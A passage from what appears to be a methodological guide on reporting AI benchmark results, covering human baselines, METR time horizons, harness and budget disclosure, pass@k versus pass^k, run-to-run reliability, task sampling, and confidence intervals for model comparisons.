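In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 volunteers from a wide range of professions in a conference room. Each person completed a short survey and a tutorial, then worked alone. Sessions were much like the later ones for ARC-AGI-3, with 90 minutes of testing and pay of $115 to $150 plus $5 for each task solved. A task advanced only if at least two people solved at least part of it within their first two attempts, the same number of attempts models get. On average, about nine or ten people tried each task, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a shorter account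 of the same study.

As with ARC-AGI-3, the 100% human baseline follows from how ARC Prize selected the tasks, and it doesn't mean that any single person solved them all. Some very hard tasks probably passed this selection by luck. If only one person in ten can solve a task, there is a 26% chance that at least two out of ten testers will solve it.

The human average also depends on which tasks it includes and how it is calculated. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 62% of all the test grids they attempted, including those from tasks that the designers later dropped. For the final benchmark, they give 66% when they count every attempt and 75% when they average by task. The 60% in the launch table is for the semi-private set. The models' scores come from the same set, so this is the fairest figure to compare them with. The higher averages probably include the public training set,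 where the designers put tasks that most people found easy.

All of these averages may underestimate what the same people could do if they tried harder. Any view of a task longer than five seconds counted as an "attempt", so a person who looked briefly at a puzzle and moved on counted as having failed it. The volunteers had limited time and earned $5 for each solution, so it often made sense to skip hard puzzles. The mix of volunteers may matter less than expected, because the researchers found no clear relationship between performance and occupation, technical experience or mathematical background.

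### Three baselines from one set of results

Suppose that four people each try the same five tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | solved | solved | solved | solved | – | 80% |
| Ben | solved | solved | – | – | – | 40% |
| Carla | solved | – | – | – | solved | 40% |
| Dan | solved | – | solved | – | – | 40% |

These results give at least three human baselines, and each supports a different claim:

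| Baseline | Value | Claim that a model can make |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 50% | Above 50%: "better than the average tester" |
| Best person | 80% | Above 80%: "better than every tester" |
| Solved by anyone | 100% | At 100%: "solves everything that at least one tester could" |

A model that solves three of the five tasks scores 60%, which is better than the average tester, worse than Ana, and well short of what the group could do between them. A publisher could truthfully report that the model "beats the human average" or that it "trails humans by 40 points".

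Keeping only the tasks that at least two people solved, as ARC Prize did, would remove tasks 4 and 5. The average would rise from 50% to 67% and Ana's score from 80% to 100%, although nobody's answers changed. A report should therefore state the rule for excluding tasks with its human baseline.

The gaps between these baselines can also be small. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and that together they solved every task. Their average score is 97.5%, the best is 98%, and the pooled score is 100%. However, two testers are too few to show whether most people would do as well.

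Another problem with using the best result as a baseline is that it rises as more people take the test. *TasteVal* had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best result as that task's baseline. Different experts may have done best on different tasks, so perhaps no single expert reached the overall baseline. Matching it is therefore harder than matching a typical expert, and an AI system that falls short may still be as good as most of the experts.

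### Human time as the baseline

For long tasks, how long people take can be more informative than whether they succeed. METR's "time horizon" uses human time as its scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, paid people to do tasks and timed them, ran each model about eight times on each task, and fitted the curve

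*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. The formula depends only on the ratio of *h* to *t*, so doubling every human time would double the model's horizon, even though the model had solved the same tasks.

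A report should explain its human times as fully as the model's results. METR's testers were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. For HCAST, the largest group of tasks, *Think Fast* (2026) reports 563 attempts by 140 people. They worked in the same software environment as the models and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other testers. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. HCAST testers could not use certain AI tools, but testers on RE-Bench, a smaller group of research tasks, could use AI, which may have raised their scores.

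Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts at each task. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. In a post on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would make its human times about 25% longer overall.

Leaving out failed attempts probably has a larger effect on the hardest tasks. If two people finish a task in three hours and two others give up after eight, the task counts as three hours long. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this makes long tasks look shorter and the models look weaker. They left out the failures because many seemed to have causes that don't apply to models. For example, some people lacked the right expertise, and the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and start another task.

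Motivation matters even more when the question is whether a model has caught up with people. By METR's own method, its testers had a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although they were paid to spend up to eight hours on a task. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post about Claude Opus 4.5, estimates the task length at which the model's and the testers' success curves cross. The figure in its title is absurdly large because the model had more or less caught up with the testers. In a comment, the post's author calculates that if properly motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the curves would cross at 35.9 minutes. The projected date for reaching human level would move only from early to late 2026.

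People who already know a project are also much faster than outsiders. When METR gave its contractors a few problems from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore describes a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer. If the same ratios held for longer tasks, a task rated at eight hours would take an experienced employee roughly 30 to 90 minutes.

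### Estimated times

If nobody has tried a task, or nobody has succeeded at it, METR can't measure how long it takes a human, so a researcher estimates the time, in some cases with help from an expert. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, 31 were listed as taking eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of them. These long tasks matter most for evaluating the strongest models.

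In March, METR (2026) checked its estimates of task length against measured times for tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at eight hours could easily take two hours or thirty-two. The measured times were also noisy, with about 80% of individual attempts falling within a factor of three.

These errors don't cancel out, because the tasks with the longest estimates tend to be those whose length someone overestimated, just as the highest exam scores tend to include some lucky guesses. A model that solves such tasks gets credit for more hours of human work than it has matched.

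METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, observing how the time horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The result suggested that the best models' 50% horizons should be about 30% shorter, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A 30% reduction would shorten Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to a little over eight. METR also tried capping every task length at eight hours, which reduced recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

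The long-term trend is more robust than any single time horizon. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives good reason to distrust the estimates of how long tasks take humans. No tester in METR's timed trials had completed the contributor's task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester he had recruited himself, and both of them earned more if that number was higher. METR's data also listed the easy version of his task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. But when he removed all the tasks with estimated times and repeated the analysis, the trend barely changed.

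He suggested this was partly because the models of the time failed most of the tasks with estimated times anyway, and warned that the errors might matter more for later models. Later models do solve some of those tasks. METR acknowledges in its post on limits that if its estimates for long tasks are systematically too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. A report that uses human time should therefore state what share of the times were measured, separately for short and long tasks, and show how the result changes without the estimated times.

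### When people are the wrong comparison

Sometimes a human baseline isn't feasible. A task may take months, only a few people in the world may be qualified to do it, or it may be too dangerous to ask of anyone, as with some tests of knowledge about biological weapons. In other cases, evaluators could test people but would learn little, such as when they already know a model can search a million records faster than a clerk. A developer who only wants to know whether a new version is better than the last one can compare the two versions' scores without a human baseline.

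A report without a human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, recommends. The best choice depends on the claim. An earlier model, tested on the same items with the same set-up, can show improvement, but both models may still be bad at the task. A deliberately weak attempt, which *TasteVal* includes for each task, gives a score that any serious attempt should beat. Random guessing serves the same purpose on a multiple-choice test with four options, where it scores 25% on average. For a claim that a model is good enough for a particular job, the most useful reference point is often the highest error rate acceptable for that job.

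When nobody can run the test on people, experts can instead estimate how long a task would take or how many of their colleagues would succeed. METR's experience suggests such estimates can be far off, so the report should state who made them, how, and whether the experts could have gained from a high or low answer. Ideally, the same experts would also estimate some tasks with known results, so readers can see how accurate their estimates are.

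### What an expert baseline is worth

Baselines from the general public are fairly cheap. ARC Prize put the cost of its ARC-AGI-2 panel at $17 per task and believes the true minimum is closer to $2 to $5. It set the pay high to encourage people to come, but only 70% of those who registered did.

Experts cost much more. A METR author, replying to the task contributor's notes, wrote that METR had spent over $150,000 on human baselines. If that sum covers all 2,529 hours of human work that Kwa and colleagues used, the rate was roughly $60 an hour. At that rate, three eight-hour attempts at each of the 26 long tasks without measured times would cost about $37,000. The real cost would be higher, since some tasks are longer than eight hours and people often fail tasks of this length.

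That is a lot for a small research group, but not compared with the cost of testing the models. By ARC Prize's figures, its twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $358,000 in total. A human baseline can also be reused for as long as the tasks and scoring stay the same, while each new model adds another testing cost.

The money could also go toward better tasks. METR found in its March analysis that the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty to its time horizons than noise in the human times does, and the collection has too few long tasks for the newest models. New tasks might well improve METR's results more than better timing of the old ones. But new long tasks also need human times, and if METR only estimates these, the larger collection will be less closely tied to measured human work.

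Expert baselines are most worth their cost when the claim is about experts and someone will act on it, for example by replacing staff or deciding that a model needs stronger safeguards. Even then, evaluators can test people on just a random sample of items, as *RAIL* did. If they have estimated how long tasks take people, they can measure the times for a random sample of those tasks and use the results to correct the other estimates. A publisher that can't afford even this can still report the model's score, as long as it doesn't claim that the model is better than people.

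## Harness, attempts, compute and time

A model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, and it may solve more tasks with more time or money. Nobody can repeat a score without knowing the conditions the model worked under. FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that Epoch AI released in September 2026, consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that nobody had settled as of August. GPT-6 Astra solved two in the official run and five across all of Epoch AI's attempts, many of which had larger budgets.

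Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe the official run closely enough to fill in most of the record that someone would need to repeat it:

| What to state | Astra's official run |
|---|---|
| Model version | a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra |
| Harness and its version | Epoch AI's public code, which uses the Inspect evaluation framework |
| Scaffold and tools | a shell, a text editor, helper agents, memory, a to-do list, math software and an offline library of 476,000 papers, but no internet |
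| Reasoning setting | not given in the description of the agent |
| Token, money and time limits | $300 and 72 hours of working time per conjecture |
| Number of attempts | one per conjecture |
| How attempts were combined | no combining; the one attempt had to produce a proof or disproof that passed an automatic checker |

Even a simple $300 limit can be applied incorrectly. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time, so the harness calculated the cost of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra's prices were about twice as high, so attempts that reached the limit had spent $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated every cost and excluded a third solution, which had cost $405. Without that correction, the score would have been 4% instead of 3%.

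They could not correct for the effect of the wrong budget information on the model. Astra could check its remaining budget, but the display still showed about $140 left when it had spent $300. It might have worked differently if it had known the true figure. The paper puts the cost of the official run at roughly $20,000, which fits 68 attempts at $300 each, but with the overspending the actual cost was probably closer to $37,000.

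### How the settings move the score

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They found that some providers replaced a model with another version under the same name, without notice. Services that route requests to several hosts could also supply copies of a model compressed to different degrees. A report should therefore give the dated model version, the provider and the date of the run.

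The software around the model changes too. One update to OpenAI's interface removed a setting and broke several scaffolds that relied on it. Some scaffolds fail without any error message, which lowers the model's score for reasons unrelated to the model. Because this software changes, a report that links to public code should also identify the exact version that produced the score.

A scaffold built for one benchmark usually did better than a general-purpose one. It did so in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. But extra tools don't always help. Adamczewski and Bloom note that on OEIS Open, a similar benchmark of unsolved conjectures, neither their more elaborate scaffold nor the library of papers improved on a basic agent.

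Raising a model's reasoning setting doesn't reliably improve its score. In 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, the higher setting gave the same accuracy or a lower one. Those models date from 2025 and the proportion may have changed, but Astra also scored lower on ARC-AGI-3 at "low" than at "none" under one of the two harnesses. If a report leaves out the reasoning setting, readers can't guess whether another setting would have done better.

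Limits on tokens, money and time matter most when a model is still working as it reaches them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all of Astra's failures in the official run ended this way. A report should also define what counts towards a time limit, because an agent may spend part of its time waiting for a busy server. Kapoor and colleagues warn that such delays may have distorted their own timings.

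The time limit can determine whether an AI agent or a human expert scores higher. Suppose an agent solves 40% of a set of tasks within one hour and 45% within eight, while a human expert solves 10% within one hour and 70% within eight. The agent is ahead at one hour, but the expert is ahead at eight. METR's RE-Bench tasks produced a similar reversal in 2024, with agents ahead of experts at short time limits and behind them at longer ones. Models have changed too much since then for that result to indicate who would win now, but a comparison at a single time limit still can't rule out a reversal at another.

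### What the money buys

More expensive runs were often little or no more accurate in the tests by Kapoor and colleagues. On eight of the nine benchmarks, some cheaper run was at least as accurate as the most expensive one. On Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on websites, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by two percentage points. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5, which scored 30%. Buyers need to know both costs to decide whether the extra three points are worth the price.

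Reports should give the number of tokens as well as the cost, because prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, so repeating an old test with the same $300 budget would allow five times as many tokens. The choice of unit also affects which models look efficient. Claude Opus 4.1 was among the best choices for its token use on three of eight benchmarks, but was among the best for its cost on only one.

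### Several attempts at the same task

When a model attempts each task more than once, a report can count success in two very different ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all of them do. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

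pass^k = *p*^*k*

The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. With one attempt, the two measures are the same. With five, they can be far apart, as these two imaginary agents show:

| | One attempt | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A solves every task 70% of the time | 70% | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| Agent B always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |

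A report that gives only "70%" doesn't distinguish agent A from agent B. A programmer who can test each answer and try again would do better with agent A. A company that wants to run an agent unattended would probably prefer agent B, since it can find out which tasks the agent fails and give those to people. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same point about failures that fall on a fixed set of tasks.

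#### Estimating the two measures

Evaluators don't know *p*, so they run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The estimates for one task, which need at least *k* runs, are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The pass@k estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, and the pass^k estimator from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Both consider every possible group of *k* runs. Pass@k is the share of groups with at least one success, and pass^k is the share with only successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs and *k* is 5. There are 252 ways to pick five runs, and 21 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 21/252, or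 8.3%. The estimate of pass@5 is 100%, because only three runs failed and every group of five therefore contains a success.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that putting the observed success rate straight into *p*^5 gives too high a figure on average. An observed 70% would give 16.8%, but a task can produce seven successes in ten when its true rate is higher or lower than 70%. For a task with a true rate of exactly 70%, repeated sets of ten runs would give an average of 24.0% by this method and 16.8% by the formula above. Evaluators also have to calculate the estimate for each task before averaging, because starting from the average success rate treats agent B as if it were agent A.

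Both estimates assume the attempts are independent. An agent that reads its failed answer and corrects it may be more useful than one that starts afresh, but its result isn't pass@k, so the report should describe the procedure. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against a cruder mistake, running one program on several test cases and counting each test case as an attempt.

#### Who picks the winning attempt

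Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, so in practice somebody has to recognize the correct one. Chen and colleagues tested an early code-writing model that solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts each, it produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of them, which is the score if the benchmark's own tests choose the program. When the researchers instead chose the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token, the score was 44.5%. A user without a test suite would have had a success rate much closer to 44.5% than to 77.5%.

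The best settings also depend on the number of attempts. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. For one of the smaller models in that study, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. A publisher that sets the temperature for pass@100 and then reports a single-attempt score from the same runs may understate the model's single-attempt performance.

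Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task on all eight of eight attempts, was about 25%. This is usually read as a sign that the agent was unreliable, as it would have been for a shop. It also shows that the agent handled some tasks almost every time and others much less often, because pass^8 would have been about 2% if every task had had the same 61% chance of success.

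The choice of *k* can also hide an improvement. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on about 500 business tasks. The training raised its average single-attempt success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business. At pass@5, the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. The training probably mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. That is valuable to users, but it doesn't support a claim that the model can now solve many new tasks.

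### Reliability from run to run

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper, covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers ran each task five times, using 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had passed a check for errors. Their earlier comment to the standards institute, in March, described 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs.

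Rabanser and colleagues divide their twelve metrics into four groups. Consistency metrics compare repeated runs, and robustness metrics record what happens when evaluators reword a request or make a tool fail. Predictability metrics measure whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety metrics cover how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm that could do. The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. They leave safety out because a rare disaster would barely affect an average.

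Accuracy rose considerably over the 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most models handled the simulated tool failures well, but many still did worse when the same request was reworded. Agents' confidence now matches their success rates more closely, but on GAIA it hasn't become noticeably better at distinguishing the tasks they solve from those they fail.

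The consistency result needs some care because of how the researchers define it. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency for that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

Agent A from the earlier example scores 16% for consistency and agent B scores 100%, but so does an agent that fails every task every time. If an agent improves from 10% to 50% on a task, its consistency on that task falls from 64% to 0%, even though the newer version is better. Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability could therefore come from models that used to fail consistently and now sometimes succeed. Pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only repeated success, but it mixes consistency with ability, which Rabanser and colleagues wanted to keep separate. It makes sense to report both consistency and pass^k.

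The score also depends on the number of runs. With only five runs per task, agent A would average about 33% instead of 16%, because five runs often agree more closely than the underlying chance would suggest. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, so results could be quite different in other set-ups.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical runs. Rabanser and colleagues did this wherever the model allowed it, and outcomes still varied. They suggest small rounding differences and changes in server load as possible causes. To measure how much a score varies between runs, evaluators have to run the tasks again.

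### Saying that a model cannot do something

After the official run, it would have been easy to write that Astra couldn't solve Erdős problem 571. In the additional attempts, it did:

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

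Astra could solve problems 74 and 126 with a $300 budget. The solutions to the other three all cost more than that, and even a larger budget didn't guarantee success. The official run shows only that Astra did not solve these three problems in one attempt at $300 with that scaffold.

A few more failures wouldn't have justified a much stronger claim. If a model fails a task five times out of five, its true chance of success could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a chance above 1%, evaluators would need about 300 failures in a row. At $300 per attempt, that would cost $90,000 for a single task. Evaluators can therefore almost never afford to show that a model cannot do an expensive task, so a report should instead give the number of attempts and the budget at which the model failed. It should also include any results at other budgets, because a score that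 is still rising at the largest budget suggests that the model would solve more tasks with more money.

A reported failure can also become outdated quickly when others solve the problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The page lists these solutions separately from the official runs and Epoch AI's other attempts, so Astra's score is still 3%.

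Claims of success also need a stated budget. The five solutions to Erdős problems cost over $220,000 in computing across all attempts, or about $44,000 each. Epoch AI also tried 56 of the remaining 63 problems between two and five times, 172 attempts in all, without solving any. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI successes in mathematics are usually announced without the failures, the number of attempts or the cost.

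### Identical settings or best effort

Evaluators who compare several models can give them all the same settings or try to get the best performance from each. Identical settings support a claim such as "model X scored higher than model Y with this scaffold and this budget". They also make it harder for a company to win by spending more effort on its own model. FrontierMath Erdős uses identical settings, and its result for five models is easy to interpret.

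Identical settings can still favor some models over others. On Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse, and OpenAI's did better with one called SeeAct. An evaluator who used only one scaffold would have unintentionally favored one company. Equal spending can also favor one model. At the prices in that study, a dollar bought twelve times as many input tokens for GPT-5 as for Claude Opus 4.1. A buyer would naturally compare models at equal spending, while a researcher who wants to know which model performs better per token would fix the number of tokens.

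Best-effort testing supports a different claim, that a model can reach at least the reported score. People need to know this when they decide whether a model could be dangerous, since a determined user won't stop at the default settings. The standards institute's draft, as Princeton University quotes it, also accepts that assessments of serious risks may focus on the best or worst case. But nobody knows how much a little more tuning would have raised the score. A low score could mean that the model is weak or that the evaluators tuned it poorly, and the company that built a model usually knows best how to set it up. Best-effort scores from different companies are therefore a poor basis for ranking models unless the evaluators give each model the same tuning time and money, and report how they used it.

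If people use a benchmark both to rank models and to judge what they can do, it is worth the extra cost to publish two results, one with identical settings for all models and one with best effort for each model. ARC Prize now does this for ARC-AGI-3. An evaluator who can afford only one should use identical settings for a ranking and best effort for a decision about risk.

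## How the tasks were sampled and how uncertain the score is

A model's score depends on which tasks are in the benchmark, even if evaluators repeat every setting exactly. Suppose a bank wants to know how well a model answers customers' emails. The population is everything the claim is about, here all the emails that customers will send next year. The bank can't sample those, so it uses a source, its archive of last year's emails. It filters these, perhaps dropping emails with attachments, and then draws 500 to score. If customers with complicated problems tend to send attachments, the score will be too high for the population, however carefully the bank grades. A report should therefore describe the population, the source, each filter and the scored items, and give the number of items left after each step.

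The score also depends on how the bank draws its 500 emails. In a simple random sample, every email in the filtered archive has the same chance of selection, so the bank can estimate the model's accuracy on the whole archive and calculate the likely error. In a stratified sample, the bank divides the emails into groups and draws at random from each. If 5% of emails concern fraud, a simple random sample would contain only about 25 fraud emails, so the bank might take 100 fraud emails and 400 others. Suppose the model handles 60% of the fraud emails and 90% of the rest correctly. The plain average over the 500 is 84%, but the estimate for the archive is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 90%, or 88.5%. To calculate the second figure, readers need the accuracy for each group and its share of the archive.

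A convenience sample, which many benchmarks use at least in part, might be the emails that one team happened to save. The bank learns how the model does on those emails but can't calculate how far the rest of the archive might differ. Experts could also write the emails, which is a good way to cover rare but serious cases, and the items can be new to the model. But the experts choose the mix, so a 30% failure rate on their emails doesn't mean that the model would fail 30% of customers.

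### Questions that the models of the day failed

Humanity's Last Exam is an expert-written benchmark from 2025 with a filter that strongly affects its scores. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, document most of the path from population to scored items:

| Step | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|
| Population | academic questions at the frontier of human knowledge, with short answers that a program can check |
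| Source | questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, who competed for $500,000 in prizes and could become co-authors |
| Filters | a test against current AI models, which about 13,000 questions passed, then two rounds of expert review |
| Scored items | 2,500 public questions, with a separate private set |

Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. If the question had an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. If it was multiple-choice, one model could get it right, since it could be right by chance. (Elsewhere, the paper instead requires the models to do worse on average than random guessing on multiple-choice questions.) The organizers logged over 70,000 attempts.

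At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues write that the low scores are partly by design. They explain that scores are above zero because models answer inconsistently, so a model can fail a question during screening and get it right later.

In an invented example, a model always solves 500 of 1,000 questions, never solves 300, and solves the other 200 half the time, so its accuracy is 60%. If the benchmark's builders keep only the questions it fails on one try, about 400 remain: the 300 it never solves and about 100 that it solves half the time. On a second run, it gets about 50 of the 400 right, or 12.5%, although its ability hasn't changed. Another model with 60% accuracy, whose successes are unrelated to the first model's, would still score about 60% on the same 400 questions.

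Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so the advantage for models outside the screening is smaller. Grok 2, which was not used in the screening, scored only 3.0%. The screening may still have helped o3-mini, which scored 13.4% on the questions without images, because it removed questions that o1 could answer but kept those that only o3-mini could answer. A report should name the screening models and mark them in the results, so that readers don't attribute a gap between them and other models entirely to ability.

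The launch scores are out of date. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, listed Claude Fable 5 first at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 second at 54.9%. By late October, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed the original exam as a "legacy" evaluation. The rise from 8.0% to 55.5% reflects real progress, but the starting score was artificially low.

Benchmark builders can also look for failures on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) presents 544 prompts based on tasks that are simple for people. One criterion for the prompts was "shock value", meaning that a failure by a leading model would be surprising. The top five models got 96 to 98% right on single attempts. These scores don't estimate how often the models get everyday requests right, because the prompts weren't sampled from everyday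 requests.

### The same items or similar ones

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. The interval is a range of plausible scores on similar questions. If evaluators repeatedly drew 100 questions at random and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy on the full population of questions.

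The usual calculation starts from the standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies from one sample to another. For *n* independent items, each right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share correct. The 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × SE. For 83 out of 100, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points and the interval is about 76% to 90%. ISED's slightly lower range matches Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for small samples. With 830 correct out of 1,000, both methods give about 81% to 85%.

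The interval estimates the model's accuracy on similar items, but a reader may care only about these 100. If the model gives the same answers every time, its accuracy on them is exactly 83%. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call accuracy on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on all potential items like those in the set "generalized accuracy". Their paper is report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

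To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues tried a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that other fields have used for a long time. It works with the log-odds of a correct answer, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which are 0 when the chance is 50% and about 1.39 when it is 80%. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) has a compact equation of this type, from a separate project in which AI models answered yes-or-no questions about 200 papers:

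log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *β* + *γ* + *r*

The term *α* is a general level, and the other three terms adjust it for the AI model, the question and the paper. NIST's version, like the formula that Desai and colleagues took from educational testing, combines the AI model's ability with the question's difficulty. An AI model with an 80% chance of answering an average question correctly has a 50% chance on a question that is 1.39 harder on the log-odds scale. The method treats the difficulties as a random draw from a wider population, so it can estimate accuracy on questions outside the benchmark.

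The researchers tested the method on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite). According to NIST's *New Report*, an online summary, the mixed model and plain averaging gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the mixed model's intervals were narrower. Intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they also allow for a different choice of questions. As a result, some pairs of AI models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions. A publisher could truthfully write "A did better than B on GPQA-Diamond" without good evidence that A would do better on similar science questions.

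The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, and NIST claims the advantage only when the statistical model fits the data well. Evaluators can partly check the fit, and the fitted difficulties are also useful. On GPQA-Diamond, question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for AI models. A benchmark stratified by such labels might therefore have a poor balance of easy and hard questions for the models being tested.

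### Two models on the same items

Suppose that model A answers 830 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 870. If the evaluators treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²)

or about 1.6 percentage points. B's lead of 4 points then has a 95% interval of 0.9 to 7.1.

This calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. Their item-level results might look like this:

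| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 810 | 20 |
| A wrong | 60 | 110 |

The models disagree on only 80 questions, and B is right on 60 of them. In a paired comparison, each question gets a 1 if only B is right, a −1 if only A is right, and a 0 otherwise. The average is 0.04, the same 4-point lead. The variance is about 0.08 − 0.04², or 0.0784, and the standard error is √(0.0784 / 1,000), or 0.9 points. The interval shrinks to 2.3 to 5.7 points with no extra runs. Miller recommends that publishers report the paired difference and its standard error whenever they compare two models. Anyone with both models' item-level results can also do the calculation.

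A common shortcut is to check whether the two models' separate intervals overlap. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, a leaderboard page from 2025, ranks one model above another only if their intervals don't overlap. In the example, A's interval is about 80.7% to 85.3% and B's is about 84.9% to 89.1%, so this rule would treat them as tied, even though both calculations of the difference favor B. The rule is a cautious way to declare a winner, so readers shouldn't take a shared rank as evidence that two models are equally good.

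Pairing can't make up for a very small benchmark. Suppose A scores 83 out of 100 and B scores 87, with two questions that only A got right and six that only B got right. The paired interval runs from about −1.5 to 9.5 points, so A could still be the better model. For the 0.6-point gap between the top two scores on Humanity's Last Exam in August, the unpaired interval would run from about −2.2 to 3.4 points if both models answered all 2,500 questions. A paired comparison might show which model is better, but it requires the item-level results.

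### Related items and repeated runs

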